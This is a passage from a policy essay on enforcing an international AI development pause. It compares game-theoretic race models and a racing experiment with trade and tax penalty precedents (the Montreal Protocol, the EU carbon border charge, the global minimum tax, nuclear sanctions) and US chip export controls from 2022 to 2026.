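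In Gan's model, the last supportable date falls from month 18.9 to month 10.9 if compute doubles every three months instead of every six.

A cap would work in the other direction, and Gan's equations give a rough idea of its effect. Suppose both countries' compute grew at half the usual rate while they complied, doubling once a year. A follower that broke out at month 24 would then have the compute it would otherwise have had at month 12. Even if its compute grew at the old rate after the breakout, the two limits would not meet until month 37.8, after the 36-month pause had ended. If the leader's own window also shrinks as compute grows, and a 12-month lead is decisive, the date moves from month 12.4 to 24.8. A complete freeze at month 12 would keep the follower's window at 8.6 months or more, and the clock would stop. (None of these cap calculations appears in the paper.)

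If compute doubled every year instead of every six months, it would grow eightfold over 36 months instead of 64-fold. The countries would give up seven-eighths of the compute they could have had, including what hospitals and banks would have used. Inspectors would also have to find undeclared chips, since a hidden stockpile shortens the window as much as a declared one.

A tax is harder to assess because the model uses a fixed growth rate for compute and therefore cannot be used to predict how much a given tax would slow purchases. A government could also refund the tax, so a verified cap looks like a more dependable way to keep the window open.

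Export controls on the follower alone have a modest effect at first. Gan finds that halving the growth of the follower's research capacity lengthens the initial catch-up time from 12 to 13.3 months. Cutting the follower's own research speed by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months, and halving diffusion lengthens it to 14.9. At the start of a pause, preventing the theft or publication of methods would therefore delay the follower more than these hardware restrictions. Slower compute growth matters more later because its effect accumulates.

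### An earlier model of compute prices

The idea of using compute prices to make AI safer predates these proposals. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) models developers that buy compute and divide it between performance and safety. Better performance raises a developer's chance of winning the race but may make its system harder to keep safe.

A higher price for everyone makes developers buy less compute for both purposes. Whether this reduces the danger depends on which effect is stronger. In one case they study, safety and performance each grow with the square root of the compute spent on them. Let θ be the percentage by which safety falls when performance rises by 1 per cent. A higher price improves safety only if θ is above 1. If θ is 1.5, doubling all compute multiplies the odds of a safe outcome by about 0.84, so a tax helps. If θ is 0.5, the same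 doubling multiplies them by 1.19, and a tax makes matters worse. (The two multipliers apply their formula and do not appear in the paper.)

Jensen and colleagues also found that a large enough subsidy to a single developer can make the chance of disaster arbitrarily low, because that developer no longer has to worry about competition. A smaller subsidy may increase the danger by making the race closer. Between states, the large subsidy would mean helping one country to an unassailable lead, which its rival would have strong reason to resist. The model has no option to pause and no international agreement, so it gives little guidance on enforcing one. It is still a warning that a compute tax does not automatically make a continuing race safer.

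### When rivals slow down without an agreement

Gan assumes that a country would always prefer to advance while its rival pauses. Fudenberg and Koh (2026), in *Cooperating Against Catastrophe*, instead derive the incentives from ongoing competition between two firms. Each firm chooses its speed at every moment, from a full stop to racing. A safety threshold, which could represent alignment research or public preparedness, rises steadily but more slowly than a racing firm's capability. While the more advanced firm is above the threshold, both firms risk a disaster that would permanently end their profits. A firm's profit increases with its own capability and decreases as its rival becomes more capable.

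Pacing means keeping level with the safety threshold. If one firm is ahead, it may wait for the other to catch up, and both then advance in step with the threshold. Whether this can last depends on how the risk of disaster compares with the profit growth that firms give up.

Suppose that a year of racing raises a firm's own profit by about 20 per cent and lowers its rival's by about 10 per cent. Safety advances half as fast as a racing firm, and the risk is the same whenever AI is ahead of it. Two firms that pace together give up about 5 per cent of profit growth a year. A firm that paces while its rival races gives up about 10 per cent. These two figures are the boundaries between three cases:

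| Risk of disaster per year of racing | What can last |
|---|---|
| Below 5% | Racing only |
| 5% to 10% | Racing or pacing |
| Above 10% | Pacing, but not permanent racing |

The percentages are invented, but the boundaries follow from Fudenberg and Koh's formulas. In the middle case, both firms would be better off if both paced, but neither can bring that about by slowing down on its own. Above 10 per cent, a firm gains from a brief slowdown even if its rival races throughout. Faster safety progress and greater patience both favour pacing.

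In the middle case, the threat that the rival will race forever can sustain pacing without a tariff or a court. It works less well if firms can hide their progress. Fudenberg and Koh let a firm's new capabilities become visible, profitable and dangerous only when it deploys them, after a fixed delay. A firm can then race in secret and build a lead that lasts after its rival responds. If firms in the example discount the future at 30 per cent a year and the risk is 6 per cent, pacing survives only if the delay is under about 10 months. At a risk of 9 per cent, it survives a delay of about six years, and above 10 per cent it survives any delay. Below 5 per cent, no amount of transparency is enough. (These delays come from applying their formulas to the example.)

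Fudenberg and Koh do not discuss taxes, but their model implies that a flat tax on profits would change neither boundary, because it takes the same share from a racing firm and a pacing firm. A progressive tax, which takes a larger share as profits grow, would lower the reward for racing. If it reduced all the profit responses in the example by a quarter, the boundaries would fall to 3.75 and 7.5 per cent. Both firms would have to face the same tax.

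Fudenberg and Koh write in a footnote that their results "might also apply to US-China AI competition", but they do not model it. Governments that care about lost lives as well as lost profits should find pacing easier. But the model leaves out conquest, coercion and any lead that removes the rival from the competition. In the model, a firm that falls behind earns less but can still respond, and the threat of future racing depends on this. A state that expected a breakout to end the competition would have less reason to fear its rival's response.

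### Models in which restraint is in a state's interest

Some authors argue that governments should not want to win an AI race. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) starts from the case for an American race to superintelligence, AI that vastly exceeds human performance at almost all cognitive tasks. That case assumes that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage and that governments understand this.

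If so, they reply, a state would have to get past three dangers to win. A rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres. A system able to defeat a great power would also threaten its owner if the owner lost control of it. Even a controlled system could give a few people enough power to end democracy at home.

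Katzke and Futerman therefore describe the situation as a trust dilemma, in which each state prefers mutual restraint and races only if it expects others to race. But in Gan's example, a country prefers to race while others hold back. The two cases call for different levers. In a trust dilemma, states mainly need verification to reassure them that others are not racing. Tariffs and chip controls can add to that reassurance, but they do not have to outweigh a gain from cheating.

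Katzke and Futerman's argument against racing depends on the dangers being serious even for a state that races in secret against a rival that has stopped. Secrecy reduces the chance of an attack, though they think a project of that size is probably impossible to hide. A lone racer can also be more careful than one in a close race. A government that expects a military advantage from AI and is confident it can control the technology could still prefer to break out of a pause. Katzke and Futerman take no position on how likely loss of control is, and they assume the military advantage only to test the argument for racing.

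*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) shows how one model can produce either situation. Two states choose between racing and a moratorium, which has no risk of catastrophe in the model. Racing improves a state's chance of winning but carries a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe if that state wins. A safe victory is worth 1 and a catastrophe costs C. The winner's advantage after a safe victory, W, ranges from 0, when the loser does as well as the winner, to 1, when the winner takes everything.

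Suppose the states are evenly matched. Their formulas then give the following thresholds for C, where greater uncertainty means that extra speed is less certain to bring victory:

| Winner's advantage and uncertainty | Pauses if its rival pauses | Pauses even if its rival races |
|---|---|---|
| W = 1, low uncertainty | C above 1.6 | C above 8.9 |
| W = 1, greater uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 2.2 |
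| W = 0.7, low uncertainty | C above 0.8 | C above 5.9 |

Between the two thresholds, the states face a trust dilemma. Below the lower threshold, both race, which Roussel and colleagues call Preemption. The last row suggests that sharing the benefits of AI could make a pause stable without any penalty, because it makes losing the race less frightening. But a promise to share is hard to enforce against the winner.

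When the states prefer to race, a trade or tax lever has to change their payoffs. If C is 1, the winner takes everything and uncertainty is low, an evenly matched state gains 0.07 by racing against a rival that has paused. A penalty larger than 7 per cent of the value of a safe victory would remove that incentive if it were certain to be imposed. This is another extension of the model, and a tariff may still be unable to impose a loss as large as 7 per cent of the value of global supremacy.

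Suppose instead that one state is well ahead and would win 88 per cent of the time if both made the same choice, and that C is 3. The leader prefers to pause whatever its rival does, but the laggard prefers to race because this raises its chance of winning from 12 to 38 per cent. Roussel and colleagues call this case Subversion. At the same C, two evenly matched states would both be willing to pause if the other did. Chip controls that widen a lead could therefore make the leader more willing to sign an agreement but the laggard less willing, which may make an agreement harder to obtain. However, in Gan's model, restricting the follower's hardware lengthens the response window, so chip controls may also make an agreement easier to police.

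Roussel and colleagues argue that the perceived cost of losing control is rising, which would bring a moratorium closer. Their evidence is mainly open letters, opinion polls, safety summits and new government institutes from 2023 to 2025. It shows growing concern but not how a government would weigh catastrophe against supremacy, which is what C measures. Two of the authors are affiliated with the Future of Life Institute, which has called for a prohibition on superintelligence, and the paper has not been peer-reviewed.

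Another author, Leonard Dung, had already questioned the size of the prize in *Against Racing to AGI* (2025), written with Max Hellrigel-Holderbaum. Roussel and colleagues cite that paper as a challenge to the assumption that the winner gains a decisive advantage. If the challenge is right, W is lower and levers have less to outweigh. But Gan notes that the paper also accepts that technological advances can make deterrence temporary, so restraint that suits both sides now may not suit them later.

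These models disagree because they differ on what governments believe about the danger of racing alone and the value of winning. Those beliefs may be wrong and may differ between governments, and neither government can easily check what the other thinks.

### An experiment on falling behind

*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) examines whether people in a race behave as these models suppose. The 338 participants, recruited online, were paired as rival technology companies. In each round, each company chose Safe or Unsafe development. Safe moved a company forward one step and Unsafe one and a half. Unsafe also had a higher immediate payoff, whatever the rival did.

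The race lasted at least five rounds, with a 20 per cent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, so it averaged nine rounds. The company that had gone furthest won 100 units of experimental money, or half that in a tie. Each time a company chose Unsafe, it became more likely to suffer a setback and lose its earnings if it won or tied. A company that always chose Unsafe faced the maximum risk, which was 10, 60 or 90 per cent depending on the group.

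The data supported neither of the experiment's two preregistered predictions. Participants chose Unsafe about as often when the maximum risk was 60 per cent as when it was 90 per cent. Their willingness to take risks in a separate gambling task did not predict their choices.

This result is discouraging for anyone who hopes to fine-tune penalties. The setback worked somewhat like a sanction that became more likely with each violation, but raising its maximum probability from 60 to 90 per cent made no detectable difference. Many participants still chose Unsafe. In a race of average length, two companies that always played safe would each expect about 59 units, while two that never did would each expect about 27 at a maximum risk of 60 per cent and about 7 at 90 per cent. (These figures are calculated from the published rules and do not appear in the paper.)

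Fernández Domingos and Han also found that people were more likely to choose Unsafe if their rival had just done so. Among participants who had played safe in the previous round and were level with their rival, the odds of choosing Unsafe were about 1.8 or 1.9 times as high if the rival had just chosen it. Those who began with Unsafe also tended to choose it later.

The evidence for the effect in the paper's title is weaker. After rounds in which both players chose Safe, players who were behind were more likely to switch to Unsafe. The statistical evidence was borderline and weakened when the analysis left out first-round choices. Among players who had just chosen Unsafe against a safe rival, the estimates point slightly the other way, with those further ahead more likely to choose Unsafe again. The experimenters found all of these patterns after the planned tests had failed, and they caution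 against treating them as causal.

The result most relevant to states is that unsafe choices tend to provoke more unsafe choices. This fits Gan's model, in which a country is expected to resume development when it discovers a rival's breakout. It also suggests that a false accusation or an ambiguous finding could start a race that neither side wanted. But governments deliberate for longer than online participants, face domestic pressure and have far more at stake. Each company in the experiment also bore only its own risk, whereas a frontier AI catastrophe could harm both sides. Participants could not sign an agreement, inspect each other in secret or impose a tariff, so the experiment cannot show whether a trade penalty would have prevented unsafe choices.

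## Past agreements backed by trade or tax penalties

Governments have used trade and tax penalties to support agreements on the ozone layer, carbon emissions, corporate tax and nuclear weapons. These governments had exports, revenue or national security at stake, unlike the volunteers in an online game. None of these agreements concerned AI, so any lesson for AI is an inference.

### The Montreal Protocol

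The Montreal Protocol of 1987 restricts chemicals that destroy the ozone layer. The best known are chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), which manufacturers used in refrigerators, aerosol cans and foam. A country that stayed out could keep using cheap CFCs while benefiting from other countries' cuts. It could also attract the factories that members were closing.

The negotiators responded by restricting members' trade with non-members, a provision that *Technical Note Parties to non Parties Provisions* (2023) describes as common in environmental treaties. Under *Article 4* (UN Environment Programme), members had one year after the treaty took effect to ban imports of the controlled chemicals from non-members. From 1993, developing countries in the treaty were also barred from exporting the chemicals to non-members. Members also had to list products that contained the chemicals, and any member that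 did not object to the list had to stop importing those products from non-members.

A country that had not signed could avoid the bans if it submitted data as proof and the members found that it was complying fully. The amended text from UNEP also treats a country as a non-member for any chemical whose controls it has not accepted. A member that rejected a later amendment could therefore lose trade in the chemicals covered by that amendment.

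The bans took customers away from non-members. Members lost some sales too, but their chemical companies were already leaving this business and hoped to sell substitutes.

The Montreal Protocol took effect in January 1989 with 29 countries and the European Community as members. In 2009 it became the first UN treaty that every UN member had ratified. The encyclopaedia article *Montreal Protocol* cites projections that ozone will return to its 1980 level by about 2040 over much of the world and by 2066 over Antarctica.

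It is hard to say how much of this the trade bans achieved. Duncan Brack, who studied the Protocol's trade rules, found that the negotiators disagreed afterwards about what the bans were for. Some thought the main aim was to make countries join, while others saw higher membership as a side effect of rules meant to stop industry from moving abroad.

Giving up CFCs also turned out to be cheap. Chemical companies had substitutes for most uses within a few years. The US government estimated that cutting CFCs would benefit Americans far more than it cost them, mainly by preventing skin cancer. By that estimate, the cuts were worth making even if no other country did the same, so the United States did not need the threat of a penalty to make them.

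Poorer countries had less reason to join, so the Protocol gave them ten extra years to make their cuts, and in 1990 the members agreed to create a Multilateral Fund, financed by the richer ones, to cover the added costs. China joined in 1991 and India in 1992. Members had already banned CFC imports from outsiders before either joined, which suggests that the bans alone were not enough. But staying out became more costly as more countries joined, so the money alone may not have been enough either. The fund also had an enforcement problem, and Duval, in a legal study of the Protocol, asks what developing countries could do if rich members failed to pay.

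The trade bans penalized countries that stayed out of the treaty, while members that broke its rules were usually questioned first. In the early 1990s, the treaty's compliance committee asked governments to explain 16 cases of persistent failure to report data. Four did not cooperate, but half of those it questioned produced some data. The Protocol is therefore better evidence that trade penalties help recruit members than that they stop members from cheating.

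Advanced chips resemble CFCs in that a few companies make them and members of an agreement could refuse to sell them to outsiders. But countries that gave up CFCs could use substitutes for refrigeration, and nobody has found a substitute for frontier AI that offers a government the same strategic advantages without the danger. If researchers found a safe way to build equally capable systems at slightly higher cost, an AI agreement would look much more like the Montreal Protocol.

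### The European carbon border charge

The European Union makes its factories hold a permit for each tonne of carbon dioxide they emit. Since January 2026, its Carbon Border Adjustment Mechanism (CBAM) has applied a similar charge to imports of iron and steel, aluminium, cement, fertilisers, hydrogen and electricity. The EU's stated aim is to stop companies from moving production to countries with weaker climate rules. The charge also works as a penalty on exporting countries that do not price carbon.

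Singh and Agarwal give the example of Indian steel in *How the European Union's carbon tax works, and why BRICS pushed back*. Making a tonne of steel in India releases 2.54 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with a world average of 1.9. At the early-2026 price of about €75 per tonne of carbon dioxide, the full charge would be about €190 per tonne of steel. Importers pay less at first because European mills still receive some free permits, which the EU plans to withdraw by 2034.

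If the exporting country has already charged the mill for its carbon, the importer can deduct that amount from what it owes the EU. The deduction gives the exporting government a reason to set its own carbon price. Suppose India charged €20 per tonne of carbon dioxide. A mill exporting steel to Europe would pay about €51 to India, and the European importer would pay about €51 less to the EU. The total cost would be the same, but India would collect part of the money.

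The incentive is weak if the mill sells mostly at home. If only one tonne in 20 goes to Europe, India would have to charge the mill about €1,000 on all 20 tonnes to keep €51 from going to the EU. The €20 price and the export share are invented, and the example ignores free permits. ETV Bharat's *Why Some Indian Exporters Have To Pay Europe For Carbon Emissions* (2026) reports that the exports exposed to the charge are worth only 0.2 per cent of India's GDP. In Bourany's climate-club simulations, a tariff based on carbon content was also a weak substitute for one on all goods.

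So far, few countries have clearly started pricing carbon because of the charge. India has been preparing a carbon market, but it was not ready a few months before the charge began, according to Business Standard's *India has not significantly advanced its CBAM preparedness, says GTRI* (2025). In October 2026, Indian and European officials were still discussing how India's carbon pricing would count. The United Kingdom wants to link its carbon market to the EU's so that each side exempts the other's goods, but it already had a carbon price. These are early results, since importers do not start buying certificates until February 2027.

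European importers legally owe the charge, but they can pass it on. Down To Earth's *EU’s carbon rules enter implementation phase, putting Indian MSMEs under pressure* quotes an Indian steelmaker whose smaller European customers have switched from raw steel to finished goods. Another manufacturer estimates that compliance and certification alone could cost a company 5 to 10 million rupees.

India's iron and steel shipments to the EU fell by 13 per cent in the first four months of the new charge, according to figures cited by Singh and Agarwal. The charge may not be the main reason, because shipments had already been falling. Business Standard reports that the value of India's iron and steel exports to the EU dropped by 35 per cent in the year to March 2025. The think tank behind that figure blames CBAM paperwork, but weak European demand could also have contributed.

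In September 2026, the BRICS group, which includes India and China, condemned border charges of this kind as protectionist. India planned to keep opposing them at the next UN climate summit, according to the Ukrainian report *Індія кинула виклик Євросоюзу* from 24tv.ua. The EU has so far kept its charge and is preparing to extend it to more goods, such as washing machines and car parts.

The United States obtained more than India did. In a joint trade statement in August 2025, the EU promised to work on additional flexibility for small and medium-sized American businesses, but this did not settle the dispute. The Indian Express' *US begins probe into EU’s carbon border tax* (2026) reports that the US Trade Representative opened an investigation into the expansion of the charge in October 2026, which could lead to retaliation. India had secured a clause in its trade deal that could entitle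 it to any concession the Americans receive. A concession to one powerful country may therefore weaken the charge for others.

One advantage of the charge over an ordinary sanction is that it earns the EU revenue. Singh and Agarwal report that the European Commission expects it to raise about €1.4 billion a year for the EU budget. An AI agreement could copy the design by charging foreign AI services for the safety costs their providers avoided at home. But carbon emissions are easier to measure than safety, and a charge on services sold abroad would not stop a government from training a model for its own use.

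### The global minimum tax

Countries have long attracted multinational companies by offering low tax rates. In 2021, more than 130 governments agreed, through the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), that large multinationals should pay at least 15 per cent tax on their profits in each country where they operate. A country that refused could hope to draw profits away from countries that complied.

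The agreement prevents this by letting other countries collect the missing tax. Suppose a company earns €100 million in a tax haven that charges it 5 per cent. It pays €5 million there, which is €10 million less than the 15 per cent minimum. The haven may collect the €10 million through a domestic top-up tax. If it does not, the country where the parent company is based may collect it.

If neither does, the undertaxed profits rule applies. Other countries where the company has subsidiaries collect the €10 million, dividing it according to how many of the company's employees and physical assets each has. If one country's share is 60 per cent and another's is 40 per cent, they collect €6 million and €4 million. (The real rules first exempt some profit linked to staff and physical assets.)

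The company pays €15 million in every case, so the haven's low rate no longer attracts it. If the haven refuses to collect the top-up tax, it only gives €10 million to other governments. In principle, one participating country that hosts a large enough subsidiary could collect the full €10 million.

This arrangement needs no central enforcer. Each government uses its own tax officials and courts to tax a company on its territory, and does not need the haven's consent. It also has less reason to drop the penalty than a government that has imposed a tariff, because dropping it would mean losing the revenue. A government could still be reluctant to carry out the threat if companies would move their subsidiaries elsewhere or another government would retaliate.

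**The American exemption.** The United States had supported the project, but the new Trump administration withdrew from it in January 2025. It objected especially to the undertaxed profits rule because foreign governments could use it to tax American companies' profits in the United States. In May, Congress considered a new tax, known as section 899, on payments to people and companies in countries with such rules.

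Mondaq's *The Side-by-side Package And The Global Minimum Tax* describes what followed. In June 2025, the other members of the G7 group of large economies agreed to exempt companies with American parents. The administration then asked Congress to drop section 899, and Congress did. In January 2026, the OECD published rules that let other countries qualify for the same exemption if their taxes were strong enough. The United States was the only country listed as qualifying.

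The exemption covers both the undertaxed profits rule and the tax that a parent company's country would otherwise collect. Domestic top-up taxes still apply, so the haven in the example can still collect €10 million from an American company. If it does not, other participating countries can no longer collect it, though the United States may collect something under its own rules. Havens could therefore win back American business by repealing their top-up taxes.

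In *Global minimum tax holds despite Trump's exemption*, Sarson thinks the new rules reduce this danger. He argues that the agreement survived because its main supporters stayed in it and few other countries can qualify for an exemption. Mondaq's *The New Pillar Two Framework* predicts that domestic top-up taxes will become the main way to enforce the minimum. Governments can still weaken the minimum by returning money to companies through tax incentives, and the 2026 rules allow more of these incentives than before.

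Both the agreement's success and the American exemption may have other causes. Some countries may have adopted the tax because they needed revenue, and EU members had a legal duty to adopt it. Officially, American companies are exempt because US law already taxes them enough. But the G7 made its concession after Congress threatened retaliation, and Mondaq's *OECD Pillar Two Side-by-Side System And New Safe Harbors* warns that Congress could revive the threat if other countries are slow to apply the exemption.

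A similar rule could support a tax on compute, though no source proposes this. If a developer's home country failed to collect the agreed tax, other members could collect it from the developer's local subsidiaries. The rule would discourage countries from becoming havens for AI companies. It would have less effect on a state laboratory or a company with no business abroad, and collecting the tax would not undo a dangerous training run. It would also mainly affect American companies, which the United States has just had exempted from the existing rule.

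### Sanctions on nuclear programmes

Nuclear weapons are a closer comparison to frontier AI because a government that breaks the rules may gain security or power that it values more than trade. The main economic levers have been controls on nuclear supplies and sanctions on states that try to build a bomb.

In 1974, India tested a nuclear device with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use. The main exporters then formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which sets common rules for selling nuclear equipment. Suppliers give up some sales, and buyers must accept inspections. These controls have not stopped all illicit trade. For example, a network run by the Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan sold uranium-enrichment technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea.

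American sanctions became more predictable in the late 1970s, when Congress passed laws that required penalties for certain nuclear activities. Miller (2014), in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions*, finds that sanctions since then have deterred states from starting nuclear weapons programmes but have not stopped programmes already under way. States that depended heavily on the United States had the most to lose, so those that started programmes were mostly isolated and hard to punish. Miller's evidence includes a statistical analysis of countries from 1950 to 2000 and studies of South Korea and Taiwan.

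Nicholas Miller reports that nearly a dozen countries began nuclear weapons programmes between 1960 and 1980, but only a couple did in the decades after. Sanctions are one possible reason, but Bell et al. (2023) describe many other American efforts, including cooperation with the Soviet Union and persuading reluctant states to sign the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. South Korea and Taiwan also relied on American military protection, which probably mattered more to them than any tariff. Miller counts this security dependence as part of a state's vulnerability, so his result is limited evidence about the effect of trade penalties alone.

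Civilian nuclear power can make sanctions more effective. Miller (2017), in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation*, argues that a power programme gives a country more of the skills needed for a bomb, but also makes a secret weapons programme easier to detect and sanctions more costly to that country. Large purchases of foreign AI chips might have similar effects if suppliers could inspect the data centres and withhold replacements. Otherwise, the chips would mostly make it easier to leave an agreement.

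**North Korea.** The UN Security Council imposed sanctions after North Korea's first nuclear test in 2006. By 2017, the Council had banned most of the country's exports, and North Korea had carried out six tests. Fourth Freedom Forum's *Getting the Balance Right* (2021) concludes that the summits with President Trump in 2018 and 2019 eased tension at first but did not halt or slow the programme.

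North Korea traded little with the states that most wanted to punish it. It relied mainly on China, which did not want the North Korean government to collapse. That government also seems to have regarded nuclear weapons as necessary for its survival, and ordinary North Koreans suffered much of the harm from the sanctions.

**Iran.** Sanctions on Iran had more effect, but they took years to build. The UN first imposed them over Iran's nuclear programme in 2006. According to the chronology in *Identifying the Effects of Sanctions on the Iranian Economy using Newspaper Coverage* (2021), the 2007 measures concerned individuals and arms, and the US did not pass a law penalising foreign banks for dealing with Iran's central bank until the end of 2011. The EU banned Iranian oil the next year. In 2015, Iran agreed to limit uranium enrichment and accept closer inspections in return for sanctions relief.

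*When Do Economic Sanctions Work Best?* (2019), from the think tank CNAS, counts the financial sanctions on Iran as a success. They probably helped, but Iranians had also elected a president in 2013 who promised to reduce the country's isolation, and the United States compromised by accepting that Iran could continue some uranium enrichment. Even if sanctions were the main cause, they took nine years to work, whereas the response window in Gan's example is 12 months or less.

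In 2018, the United States left the nuclear agreement with Iran and reimposed sanctions, although inspectors had found that Iran was keeping to the limits. Iran began to exceed them the next year. Israel and the United States bombed Iranian nuclear sites in June 2025, and UN sanctions returned that September.

CNAS (2019) had already warned that the United States was weakening its lever by punishing adversaries even after they limited their nuclear programmes. A reviewer in an ISSF roundtable on Miller's later book attributed the problem to domestic politics, because a new president may be tempted to abandon a commitment made by a president from the other party. Other countries would have the same reason to doubt an American promise to lift tariffs or restore chip sales in return for restraint on AI.

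Miller's finding suggests that penalties would do little to sustain an agreement between the United States and China, because both already have advanced AI programmes and neither depends on the other for military protection. Penalties may work better at deterring other countries from starting frontier programmes, at least if those countries rely on foreign chips and allies.

### How often sanctions succeed

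Whether the Iran case counts as a success depends on how success is defined. The same problem affects the large datasets, whose success rates differ widely.

| What researchers counted | Share counted as a success |
|---|---|
| Imposed sanctions, in Robert Pape's strict recount of an early dataset | About 5% |
| Imposed sanctions, in two large datasets | About 25% |
| Some meaningful change in behaviour | About 40% |
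| Stated goals fully achieved | About 35% |
| Stated goals at least partly achieved | About 50% |
| Threats and imposed sanctions together | Over 50% |

The figure of about a quarter and the figure that includes threats both come from *Economic Sanctions* (Felbermayr, Morgan and colleagues, 2024), which reviews the research. The 40 per cent figure comes from CNAS. The New York Times (2022) reported the two figures for stated goals from the Global Sanctions Data Base.

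That database now covers 1,547 cases from 1950 to 2023. Its researchers compare each government's declared goals with official statements about the result. But a government may declare victory to justify lifting sanctions, or the goal may have been met for another reason. Elliott's *Economic Sanctions and US Power* describes an older dataset of 204 cases. Its compilers scored both how far the goal was met and how much the sanctions contributed, which required more judgment. They left out symbolic aims, such as satisfying public anger at home.

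The success rate also depends on whether ongoing cases are counted. Felbermayr and colleagues report that about 40 per cent of the 455 sanctions meant to defend human rights have ended in full or partial success, and a similar share are still in place. Among only the sanctions that have ended, the success rate is about two-thirds.

Datasets of imposed sanctions omit cases in which the threat alone worked. Suppose 100 governments want to start a forbidden project and the threat of sanctions deters 80. The other 20 go ahead, and sanctions persuade two of them to stop. The dataset would show a success rate of 10 per cent, although the policy had prevented or ended 82 of the 100 projects.

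But the data would look the same if only 20 governments had ever wanted the project and the threat had deterred nobody. A low success rate is therefore weak evidence that sanctions fail, but it is also not evidence that the threat deterred other governments. Researchers need to estimate what governments would have done without the threat, which Miller does by comparing states that depended on the United States to different degrees.

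Morgan, Bapat and Kobayashi (2014) address part of the problem in *Threat and Imposition of Economic Sanctions 1945-2005* by including explicit threats. Of their 1,412 cases, 567 never went beyond a threat. They exclude standing threats against states that have not broken a rule, because counting every such state as a success would greatly exaggerate how well threats work. The penalty clause in an AI agreement would be a standing threat, so the dataset cannot show how often such clauses deter a breach.

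The higher success rate for threats may also partly reflect the issues in dispute. Nearly half the cases in this dataset are trade disputes, in which a government might have to give up a tariff or a subsidy. Felbermayr and colleagues note that sanctions work better on human rights than on territorial disputes or regime change, and better at preventing wars than at ending them.

Costly sanctions can still fail because other countries may replace the lost trade. China and India bought 26 per cent of Russia's crude oil exports before the war in Ukraine and nearly 75 per cent by early 2023. Felbermayr and colleagues cite research suggesting that Russia's closer trade with China, India and Turkey may have more than made up for its losses from sanctions. *Bystander on the Fence* (2026) models this problem and finds that a coalition can achieve more than a single country when its members account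 for a large share of demand for the target's exports.

States that impose sanctions usually suffer only small, brief losses, according to a review by Felbermayr and colleagues. But these states choose when to act and are usually larger than their targets, so the finding may not apply to sanctions between the United States and China. The review also cites a study in which targets were more likely to comply with financial and military sanctions than with trade sanctions, which were more likely to end because the state imposing them gave up.

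In the dataset that includes threats, cases with a recorded end lasted 2.4 years on average. Many sanctions that eventually worked would have been too slow to stop an AI breakout.

### Conditions that recur

| Case | Gain from staying out or cheating | Effect on the states imposing the penalty | Closest AI equivalent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Montreal Protocol | Small once substitutes existed | Minor loss of sales | Refusing chips or AI trade to non-members |
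| Carbon border charge | No need to price carbon across the economy | Revenue, but dearer imports | A charge on AI services from states with weak safety rules |
| Global minimum tax | Profits and investment from low taxes | Revenue | Collecting a compute tax that the home state does not |
| Nuclear sanctions | Security and power | Usually small, but larger if trade is important | Chip bans and sanctions on a new frontier programme |

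Penalties have worked best when complying demanded little of states. The nuclear cases are a partial exception, in which the threat of penalties seems to have deterred states that depended on the United States and had not yet invested heavily in a weapon. A penalty for AI would therefore be more likely to work before a government has built large data centres and come to rely on frontier systems.

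Penalties have also worked better when the target could end or avoid them by changing its policy. A country outside the Montreal Protocol could recover its trade by following the rules, and a tax haven can keep the revenue from a top-up tax by collecting the tax itself. Iran, however, lost its sanctions relief even though it followed the rules. *Understanding and improving sanctions today* (Sabatini and Isard, 2025) recommends that governments announce a clear and limited goal from the start. For AI, one such goal would be to keep training runs below a set limit. Demanding that a rival not take the lead in AI would be too broad, because the rival could hardly accept without giving up its own ambitions.

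Collective penalties have been more reliable against small states than large ones. The global minimum tax makes it pointless for a small tax haven to undercut other countries, but the United States obtained an exemption. Europe also promised the United States flexibility on its carbon border tax, while India got only the chance to share in any concession Europe makes.

The minimum tax can survive without American companies because it still applies to companies from other countries. A pause agreement would achieve little if it exempted the United States or China, since they have the leading AI programmes. The precedents therefore support using trade or tax penalties to keep other countries in an agreement more than they support using them against the United States or China.

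## Chip controls and tariffs in use, 2022 to 2026

The United States and China already use trade levers against each other over AI, although they have no AI agreement to enforce. The United States has restricted China's supply of AI chips and chip-making machines since October 2022. China has responded mainly by restricting exports of minerals that American industry needs.

### American controls

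The first American rules required a licence to sell China any chip that exceeded two limits, one on computing performance and one on how quickly the chip exchanges data with other chips. They also covered machines for making advanced chips. Japan and the Netherlands, where other leading makers of these machines are based, introduced their own controls in 2023.

Nvidia responded with chips for China that computed as fast as its best products but exchanged data more slowly, which kept them under the second limit. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped that limit from its criteria, so these chips needed a licence too. Nvidia then designed a much weaker chip, the H20. The department added high-bandwidth memory to the controls in December 2024 and the H20 in April 2025, but three months later it agreed to license the H20.

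Chinese companies could also rent advanced chips abroad. National Law Review's *BIS Buys a New Toaster* (2026) reports that Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand rose into the top ten importers of AI chips as demand in China fell. American rules already barred exports to other countries "for an entity" based in China, but did not expressly mention rental. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) quotes earlier official guidance that the export rules did not cover providing computing capacity.

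In November 2026 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued a rule to stop this. According to National Law Review's *BIS Targets Remote Access to Advanced Computing* (2026), a supplier now needs a licence if it knows its chips will go to a data centre anywhere in the world that gives a Chinese company more than a set amount of computing power. The rule can also apply to chips already installed abroad, if the data centre starts renting them to such a customer. Exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, with an exception for some American buyers.

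The threshold equals about 750 of Nvidia's H100 or H200 chips, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That is far fewer than a frontier data centre holds, but still useful. At 40 per cent of their rated speed, 750 chips would take about 40 days to perform 10^24 operations, the most that Scher and colleagues' draft agreement would allow in one training run. This calculation does not appear in the rule. A Chinese company might also rent smaller amounts of computing power from several unconnected operators.

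BIS maintains that its 2023 rule already prohibited such rentals, so companies that relied on the earlier guidance may have broken the law without knowing it. This gives other companies less reason to trust that following the current rules will protect them.

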